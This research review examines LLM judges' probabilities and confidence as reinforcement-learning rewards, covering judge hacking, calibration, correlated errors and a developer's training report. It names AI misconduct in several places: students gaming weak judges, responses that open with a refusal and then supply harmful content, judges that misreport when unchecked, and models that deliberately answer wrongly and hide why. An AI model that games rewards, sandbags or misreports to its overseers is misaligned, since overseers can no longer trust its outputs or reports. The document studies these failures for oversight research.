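*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) describes RLSC, a method that uses no judge and rewards each response with the probability that the student itself assigned to it. Averaged over the student's responses, this reward is the sum of *p*(*y*)² over all possible responses *y*, which is the chance that two independent responses are identical. This average is highest when the student always gives the same response.

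Suppose a student can write only two responses to a question, a right one with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. If each response's reward is its probability, the average reward is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Training raises this average by making the more common response even more common, until the student always gives the right answer. If the probabilities were reversed, the same training would make the student always wrong. The method can help when a student's most common answer is usually right, but it adds no information about which answers are right.

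Li, Skripkin and colleagues recommend smoothing the reward by adding a constant, such as 0.1, to each response's probability. With this smoothing, confidence may hardly affect the reward. A 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.97 has a total probability of about 0.0001, so its weight is 0.1001. A response half as likely has a weight of 0.10005. For long solutions, the method therefore comes close to training the student to imitate its own samples. The program draws these samples at a low temperature, which favours likely text, so imitation alone would make the student's output less varied.

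On MATH500, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 51.4% to 72.6% after 10 or 20 training steps, a gain of 21.2 points. In a different experiment, random rewards improved the same model by almost the same amount, 21.4 points. Li, Skripkin and colleagues report no random-reward run and acknowledge that the original model "often fails to function properly" in their tests. Their result therefore can't establish that confidence caused the improvement.

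Some methods instead use the student's probability of the *reference* answer. *RLPR* (2025) keeps the student's reasoning but replaces its final answer with the reference answer, then rewards the average probability the student assigns to the reference answer's tokens. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely therefore gets a higher reward. This reward includes information from outside the student, but it requires the reference answers that a judge is supposed to replace.

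Rewards of this kind can use either the probability that the student gives the right answer or the logarithm of that probability. If the probability falls from 0.01 to 0, the student loses almost no reward in the first case but a great deal in the second. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that students trained on the logarithm kept some probability on every plausible answer, and so were less confident when wrong.

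### When the judge's scores rise and accuracy doesn't

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used a judge's recalibrated token probability as the reward and got a much worse result than Agnihotri and Kapoor. The students, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained to solve the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. Each judge was given a problem and a solution and replied "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The study covers 12 pairings of judge and student, with two to four runs each.

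The table shows some of these pairings, and a control with an answer key, on 200 problems kept out of training. A judge "accepts" an answer if it scores above a threshold. Wang set this threshold at the start so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Student | AUROC at start | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
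| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% | – |

The judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings. With the answer key as the reward, the larger student gained 5.4 points on a bigger set of 500 problems. The smaller student made no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat results are weaker evidence against the judges.

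The wrong answers that the judges scored highly were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, the student calculated that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this solution 0.82.

Accuracy on sampled answers can hide this failure. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger student's accuracy had risen 23 points with ordinary random sampling, but only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when it always chose the most probable next token. The student had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already preferred. This also happened early in the answer-key runs, so it is not by itself a sign of hacking.

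Both studies rewarded students with token probabilities from a Qwen judge, but only Agnihotri and Kapoor's student clearly improved. Their judge was about four times larger than Wang's largest Qwen judge and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.94 during training against at most 0.89 at the start of Wang's. Their program also penalised drift from the starting model, which Wang's did not. Only Wang's program divided credit by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify meaningless differences in groups where every answer is wrong. No experiment separates these possible causes, but the judge's ranking ability is a plausible one, because across Wang's 12 pairings, judges with a higher starting AUROC tended to be fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14).

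In Wang's experiments, each pairing took an average of between 13 and 49 steps to reach 30% of the maximum possible rise in wrongly accepted answers. A run of 100 steps is therefore long enough for a student to exploit a weak judge, but the absence of hacking in such a short run doesn't rule out slower exploitation of a strong judge later.

### A probability or a verdict

If a judge's probability is useful only for separating correct responses from incorrect ones, a developer could reward the verdict and ignore the exact number. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability for a fixed question without writing text. On harmful requests, the student's reward was one minus the probability that its response helped to cause harm. In a second version, the reward was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

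Using the probability as the reward preserved more of the differences between responses than using the verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of groups under the verdict and in 70–75% under the probability. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the probability gave it a usable signal in about three times as many groups.

The starting model complied with 28.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. In two runs that used the probability as the reward, the rate fell to 4.0% and 15.3%. In two that used the verdict, it fell to 16.3% and 16.7%. The two probability runs differ too much for HarmBench alone to show which reward is better.

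A second measure, meant to detect reward hacking, counts responses that a separate safety model labels harmful but that Jev rates safe with a probability of at least 0.93. In the main Llama experiment with the probability reward, the share of such responses to harmful prompts fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. In the two runs with the verdict reward, it rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, even though HarmBench results improved.

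That evidence depends heavily on the safety model. A human check of two probability runs looked at responses that had passed with high confidence but that the safety model had flagged. Only 13% were judged harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. Nobody checked the verdict runs this way. The increase was statistically clear only on medical and mental-health prompts, and a second safety model found no significant change on those prompts.

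A probability reward didn't always prevent hacking either. Lee, Moon and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier. In one of two runs, the rate of responses that WildGuard confidently passed but the second safety model classified as harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of these responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

Rewarding safety alone also made the students less useful. On harmless prompts, the basic reward only encouraged them not to refuse, and a separate judge preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original model's 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a judge's helpfulness score to the reward raised these rates to 59% and 53%. A well-calibrated answer to one question can still be a poor reward if the question leaves out something the developer wants.

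*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four rewards computed from one judge's output: the probability, its logarithm, its log-odds and a yes-or-no verdict. The logarithm produced the largest accuracy gains on both arithmetic and code, and the verdict produced the smallest average gain. This result fits the theoretical argument for the logarithm, but the experiment was a pilot with one run per reward. The researchers also asked the judge about an answer's source rather than its correctness.

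### A written number as the reward

A short literature search found no experiment that rewarded a student with a judge's written probability that its answer was correct. It therefore found no controlled comparison between written and token probabilities as rewards, though one may exist. Agnihotri and Kapoor's design could provide this comparison if it included one more reward, the probability written by the original Qwen3.8-27B. Each reward would need several runs, since a single run couldn't distinguish between even the two judges they tested.

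In the closest experiment, from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an 8-billion-parameter judge read a science answer and wrote "yes" or "no" for each criterion in a rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. Training on this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter student's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.594. Using probabilities from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter judge instead raised it to 0.643 and took less than a tenth of the judging time.

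This comparison favours the probe. The researchers fitted it to labels from GPT-4o, which also graded the finished students, so the probe, unlike the larger judge, was trained to match the final grader's standards. The researchers did not train a student on random rewards. Human reviewers preferred the probe-trained student to the starting model in 72 of 100 cases, but they didn't compare it with the student trained on written verdicts.

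The researchers tested token probabilities on fixed answers but not as a reward. On the science criteria, the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with GPT-4o was 0.609 for written verdicts, 0.756 for token probabilities and 0.864 for the probe, where 1 is perfect. But agreement on fixed answers doesn't predict the result of training. The student trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe scored 0.506, the lowest of any trained student in the comparison.

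A written probability could distinguish more answers than a yes-or-no verdict, but frequent ties, like those in Landesberg's tests, may remove much of that advantage. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that multiplying a reward for success by a judge's score adds nothing to the ranking of a group of answers when they all have the same score.

Developers of large models already train with written judgments, though mostly grades and comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite DeepSeek-V4, where the model being trained also judges answers against a rubric, and Kimi K3, where a judge writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament of paired comparisons. They say neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

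## Failures in oversight: stress tests and reports from training runs

Tests of calibration and ranking use answers that researchers have already collected, so they can miss weak points that training later exposes. To find these, researchers have deliberately altered answers, compared the mistakes of different judges, and examined student models after training. Most of these experiments used reward models, verdicts or token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so they indicate where stated confidence could fail but not how often it does.

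### Answers that claim to be certain

A student model can state its confidence in its answer, and that statement becomes part of the text the judge scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether such statements raise the scores that reward models give.

The researchers started with RewardBench pairs, each containing a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They added an instruction to the prompt explaining a confidence scale, and added a line to each response giving a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The scores were assigned at random, regardless of the response's quality.

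| Share of comparisons | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama reward model | Llama reward model after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response wins, no confidence added | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Better response with low confidence beats worse response with high | 41% | 64% | 48% | 69% |
| High confidence beats low on the same better response | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence beats low on the same worse response | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |

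When the worse response had the high confidence score, ArmoRM gave the better response the higher reward only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Tulu 2 DPO, a chat model whose probabilities can serve as a reward, was much less affected, so the size of the bias depends on the model.

Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on the Llama reward model's scores. After ordinary training, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on CommonsenseQA was 0.18. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts also asked the model to state its confidence, ECE rose to 0.27 and AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.56. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 0.91 after ordinary training and 0.98 after training with the confidence requests.

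Leng and colleagues propose two fixes that need no new labels. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each response. The model learns to score the high-confidence version higher when the response is the better of a pair, and the low-confidence version higher when it is the worse. The last column of the table shows the result.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. The program removes the confidence line, scores the remaining text, and compares that score *r̂* with a running average *r̄* of recent scores. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the student's reward is

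*r* = *r̂* + 2(*r̂* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5).

If the average score is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.6 with a confidence of 0.2. The student therefore gains by claiming high confidence only when its answer scores above average.

On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.19 and PPO-C lowered it to 0.15. Both also raised accuracy slightly. The ranking of answers by confidence hardly improved, with AUROC rising from 0.52 to 0.55 and 0.56. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC fell with both methods.

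This may be partly because neither method rewards an accurate probability. The PPO-C reward is linear in *s*, so it favours reports of 0 or 1, like the linear scoring rule described at the start. The score *r̂* is also still the reward model's estimate.

A developer who uses a judge's confidence as a reward can delete explicit confidence statements before the judge reads the answer, which is the simplest part of PPO-C. This doesn't remove a confident tone from the reasoning. A judge asked specifically about correctness may also be less easily swayed by confident language than a model trained on preferences. A developer can easily repeat the test by attaching claims of high and low confidence to the same answers and checking whether the judge's number changes.

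### Confidence that rises during an argument

Some oversight schemes have models criticise and defend an answer over several turns. A judge should become less confident when it reads a good objection. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how confidence changes in such exchanges, but the debaters rated their own chances and there was no neutral judge.

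Ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately gave its probability of winning. In further debates, each model argued against a copy of itself.

| Debate | Average after opening | Average after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
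| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50% at every stage. The average started above 50% and rose further. By the end of 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides estimated their chance of winning at 75% or more.

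The timing of the question may explain part of the rise. Each model gave its rating just after writing a speech that its opponent hadn't yet answered, when its case looked strongest. A good forecaster would allow for the coming reply. The rise also shrank to three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when the prompt told each model to consider explicitly why its opponent might win. Like Hsiao's warning about overconfidence, this instruction takes little effort and changes the stated confidence. But Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check whether it made the forecasts for individual debates more accurate, because they used AI judges to decide the winners, and those judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates.

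The result may not apply to a judge that reads a finished exchange, because that judge has no side to defend. It is more worrying for a judge that writes a verdict, receives the student's reply and then updates its stated confidence, because that judge has already taken a position. A developer can avoid this by giving the whole exchange to a fresh copy of the judge and asking for one confidence rating.

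### Mistakes that models share

A judge that would have made the same mistake as the student is likely to assign high confidence to the student's wrong answer, and that confidence reflects agreement between the two models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree on a wrong answer, using the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 open models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

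The researchers then used the best model from each provider as a judge that accepted any answer matching its own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider.

Suppose a judge accepts a student's answer whenever it matches the judge's own. On 100 four-option questions, the judge answers 80 correctly and the student answers 60 correctly, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts nine wrong answers. It then accepts 64 answers in total, four more than the student got right, and about one in seven accepted answers is wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the judge would accept five wrong answers on average, and its estimate of the student's score would be correct at 60.

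Comparing only answers is a crude way to judge, and a judge that reads the student's reasoning might catch some of these mistakes. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with a faulty answer key. But newer, more careful judges share errors too.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right on 91–93% of pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that each err on 8% of pairs would both err on 0.6% if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

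A panel of such judges therefore provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], which is 1.4 for these three. On a set of safety comparisons, these judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

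Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of much smaller open models, which is reassuring for training with a stronger judge. Given how often each group erred, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.5, but 0.07 is still low. A large gap in ability may therefore protect against shared mistakes, though the protection would weaken as the student caught up. However, the study compared judges with other judges, not with the answers of a student they were training.

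*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, the commercial judge that returns probabilities. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort, so using one as a second judge would have caught few of them. The paper counts a disagreement with human raters as an error, and lists disagreement among the raters as one possible cause, so Jev may have been right in some of these cases.

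### Favouring similar models

A judge may also score an answer highly because a similar model wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research on this bias and the main objection to it, that models from the judge's own family may in fact write better answers. Some studies address the objection by using tasks with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted for response quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family. Other work extends the finding to models that merely behave alike.

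One proposed explanation for the bias is familiarity, since judges tend to favour text to which they assign a high probability. If that is right, the bias should be strongest when the student started from the same model as the judge or learned from its outputs. Both conditions are common because developers often choose a judge from the model family they already use. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's scores with an answer key separately for each student, which would measure the bias whatever its cause.

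### How a judge's doubt spreads

Yue and Vance trained student models, which the studies of shared errors didn't do. They found that a judge's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions, but its mistakes about a whole kind of question spread widely.

On training questions, each judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The students had mostly memorised which wrong answers were rewarded on specific questions.

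The judges gave lower scores to correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, than to correct answers about those of present-day countries. Llama-3.1-8B's 750 training questions included twelve about former-state capitals that it answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers at the strictest threshold. After training, the student replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 former-state capital questions it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the student gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions, so training had suppressed the answers without erasing the knowledge.

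To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The student refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when the program accepted all twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them.

Adding judges didn't help. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The two students rewarded by a majority vote of five judges refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Their overall accuracy and refusal rates were about the same as those of students trained with equally frequent random rejections, so a developer who tracked only those two numbers would have missed the problem.

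A stronger judge did help. Students trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge refused no questions about these capitals. Yue and Vance also suggest counting the judge's rejections for each kind of question before training, and the student's refusals for each kind afterwards.

The reward in these experiments came from a threshold on a token probability, which made the damage worse. If the probability itself had been the reward, "Rome" would have earned 0.96, well above the 0.5 for "I don't know". That would have protected some of these answers, though not those that the judge scored below 0.5. The experiments covered only short factual answers. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections didn't cluster by kind, so nobody knows how common such clusters are.

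### When the student is better than the judge

A judge may be stronger overall than the model it grades and still be weaker on part of the task. In comparisons by Kim and colleagues, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the student answers 90 correctly: 78 of the 80 the judge gets right, and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. The judge rejects those 12 correct answers. If the two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge also accepts about five of the student's eight wrong answers on those 20 questions. The student's measured accuracy is then about 83%, although its true accuracy is 90%. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the student can raise its reward only by adopting the judge's mistakes.

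Rejecting correct answers can also make a student stop answering. One of Yue and Vance's answer keys listed so few accepted answers that it rejected 37–39% of correct ones. Llama trained on this key refused to answer 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than its untrained version. In four of six Qwen runs, the model ended up replying "I don't know" to every question. The key was a simple text-matching program, but a judge that fails to recognise good answers would give the student the same signal.

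The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a judge may be able to follow a proof it couldn't have written. Checking works best when the answer includes its own evidence, as a proof does but a one-word reply doesn't. Yue and Vance cite a 2025 study by Krumdick and colleagues in which judges struggled to assess answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, unless they had a reference. Developers can help the judge by giving it a reference, tools or more time to reason.

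Good calibration would also limit the harm. A well-calibrated judge would give similar, middling scores to all attempts at a problem beyond its ability, so GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the scores would hardly change the student. But the judges tested so far are most overconfident on hard problems and on code, where students are most likely to surpass them.

### A judge that misreports

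The failures described above can happen even if a judge always writes its best estimate. A judge might also write "0.9" when it has information that the answer is wrong. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report the information it has *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Training can produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive. Suppose a developer trains a judge on marks from people whose only mistake is that they always accept polished proofs with a hidden gap, which make up 5% of the data. A judge that reports its own assessment agrees with the marks 95% of the time, while one that predicts the marks agrees 100% of the time, so training favours the second. Random marking errors wouldn't have this effect, because neither judge could predict them. A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards accurate forecasts of the mark.

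In a more speculative version of the argument, the judge has aims of its own, such as shaping how the student turns out. It might then report its confidence honestly whenever it expected to be checked and misreport it otherwise.

The counter-argument is that honesty can be the easiest policy to learn. To misreport, a judge has to predict which errors its overseers will miss, which is harder than describing what it found. Honest admissions are also easy to confirm because they point to the evidence. If an overseer confirms an honest admission 80% of the time and accepts a false report 50% of the time, honesty is rewarded more often, even though the overseer is easy to fool.

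This reasoning is weaker for subtle faults. If an overseer would spot a fault only 1% of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time, the model earns more reward by not mentioning the fault. The reasoning is also weaker when the model reports that nothing is wrong, because confirming "this proof is correct" takes as much work as checking the proof.

OpenAI has tested a related method in which a model wrote a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the report only for honesty. In one experiment, the tasks limited the number of words in each sentence, and the same weak judge scored both the answers and the reports. The judge was bad at counting, and it missed more of the violations in the answers as training went on. The reports still became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%.

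That result supports the counter-argument for faults that are easy to point out. In a different test, models deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid a consequence of scoring well, and the trained model often admitted the wrong answers but left out the reason. In both cases a model described its own conduct in words, which differs from a judge stating a probability about a student's answer.

Two other findings are weak evidence that current models don't hide much. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the average opening bet was 64.1% when bets were private and 63.5% when debaters could see each other's bets and so could gain by bluffing. Radharapu and colleagues fitted linear probes to judges' activations, and the probes ranked verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence did. If the activations had contained a much better assessment than the judges stated, in a form that a simple probe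 could read, the gap should have been larger.

Grading a random sample of the student's answers can also reveal misreporting by the judge, provided the judge can't tell which answers are in the sample. Students may also learn to manipulate a judge deliberately, and measuring the judge's calibration on ordinary answers doesn't show how well it resists manipulation.

### A developer's account of training against a judge

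The Indian company Gnani.AI describes in unusual detail how it trained a student against a judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. The judge wrote helpfulness scores and a ranking, not probabilities. The company did not release the trained model.

Each group contained 16 responses to a prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls to the judge, so the program arranged the responses in a ring and compared neighbours, which took only 16 calls. The student improved on several benchmarks unrelated to the judge, and it gained 13.2 points on one of them, a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench. But it lost abilities that the judge's score didn't protect.

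The most severe loss was in reasoning. The judge saw only the final response, and the length of the hidden reasoning drifted, so the developers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score rose. The bonus caused the fall, but anyone relying on the judge's score would have thought training was going well. The developers next penalized reasoning that was shorter or longer than a target length, which cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applied only above a generous limit.

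Translation into English also got worse. The share of responses written in the English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the student often copied the Indian-language source text. The reward included a term for consistent use of script, which would have discouraged correct translations into English if it favoured the script of the prompt.

The student also scored 24 to 38 points lower on tasks that required copying a short answer from a passage. Most of the drop came from putting the answer in a sentence. The benchmark measures word overlap, so adding 12 extra words to a correct two-word answer lowers its score from 100 to 25. The answer is usually still there, and a reader might prefer the sentence.

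These losses don't show that judges are worse than exact checkers, because a similar problem appeared in Gnani.AI's released model, which was trained on four kinds of checkable task without this judge. The share of Indian-language extraction questions that it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. In both runs, the student lost a behavior that the reward didn't require.

The developers tried to stabilise training by having exact checkers score 30% of the prompts. The program discarded 35–49% of the checker-scored groups because all 16 responses had the same score and so provided no signal. The judge always ranked one response above another, so the program kept all of its groups, and the actual mixture was about 80% judge-scored and 20% checker-scored. Training the student to match the token probabilities of its earlier version worked better, recovering 81% of the losses and keeping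 much of the gain.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the judge's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7% because some analyses ended before the verdict. A judge that writes its probability last can also reach the limit before stating it. If the training program then records a zero, it penalises whichever answers take longest to assess.

### What other developers disclose

Few developers publish this much about their judges. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 may have measured their judges' calibration without reporting it.

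One AI safety researcher said in an online discussion that they had not seen language model developers trust the probabilities that models state. When developers use a model as a classifier, for example to detect harmful requests, they usually choose a threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms, then have testers try to get harmful requests past the classifier. Developers need labeled examples to do this, but the model's probabilities don't have to be accurate.

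The same researcher doubted that overconfidence by itself makes reward hacking worse, since multiplying all the scores by a constant factor leaves their order unchanged. On this view, the dangerous judge is one that scores bad answers above good ones. The GRPO arithmetic given earlier supports this, except that the scale of the scores can affect how far the student moves. Using a threshold to set the reward adds another risk. In Yue and Vance's experiments, Llama lost about 40% of its correct answers on former-state capitals with two of the four judges, even at a threshold that accepted as many answers as the answer key did.
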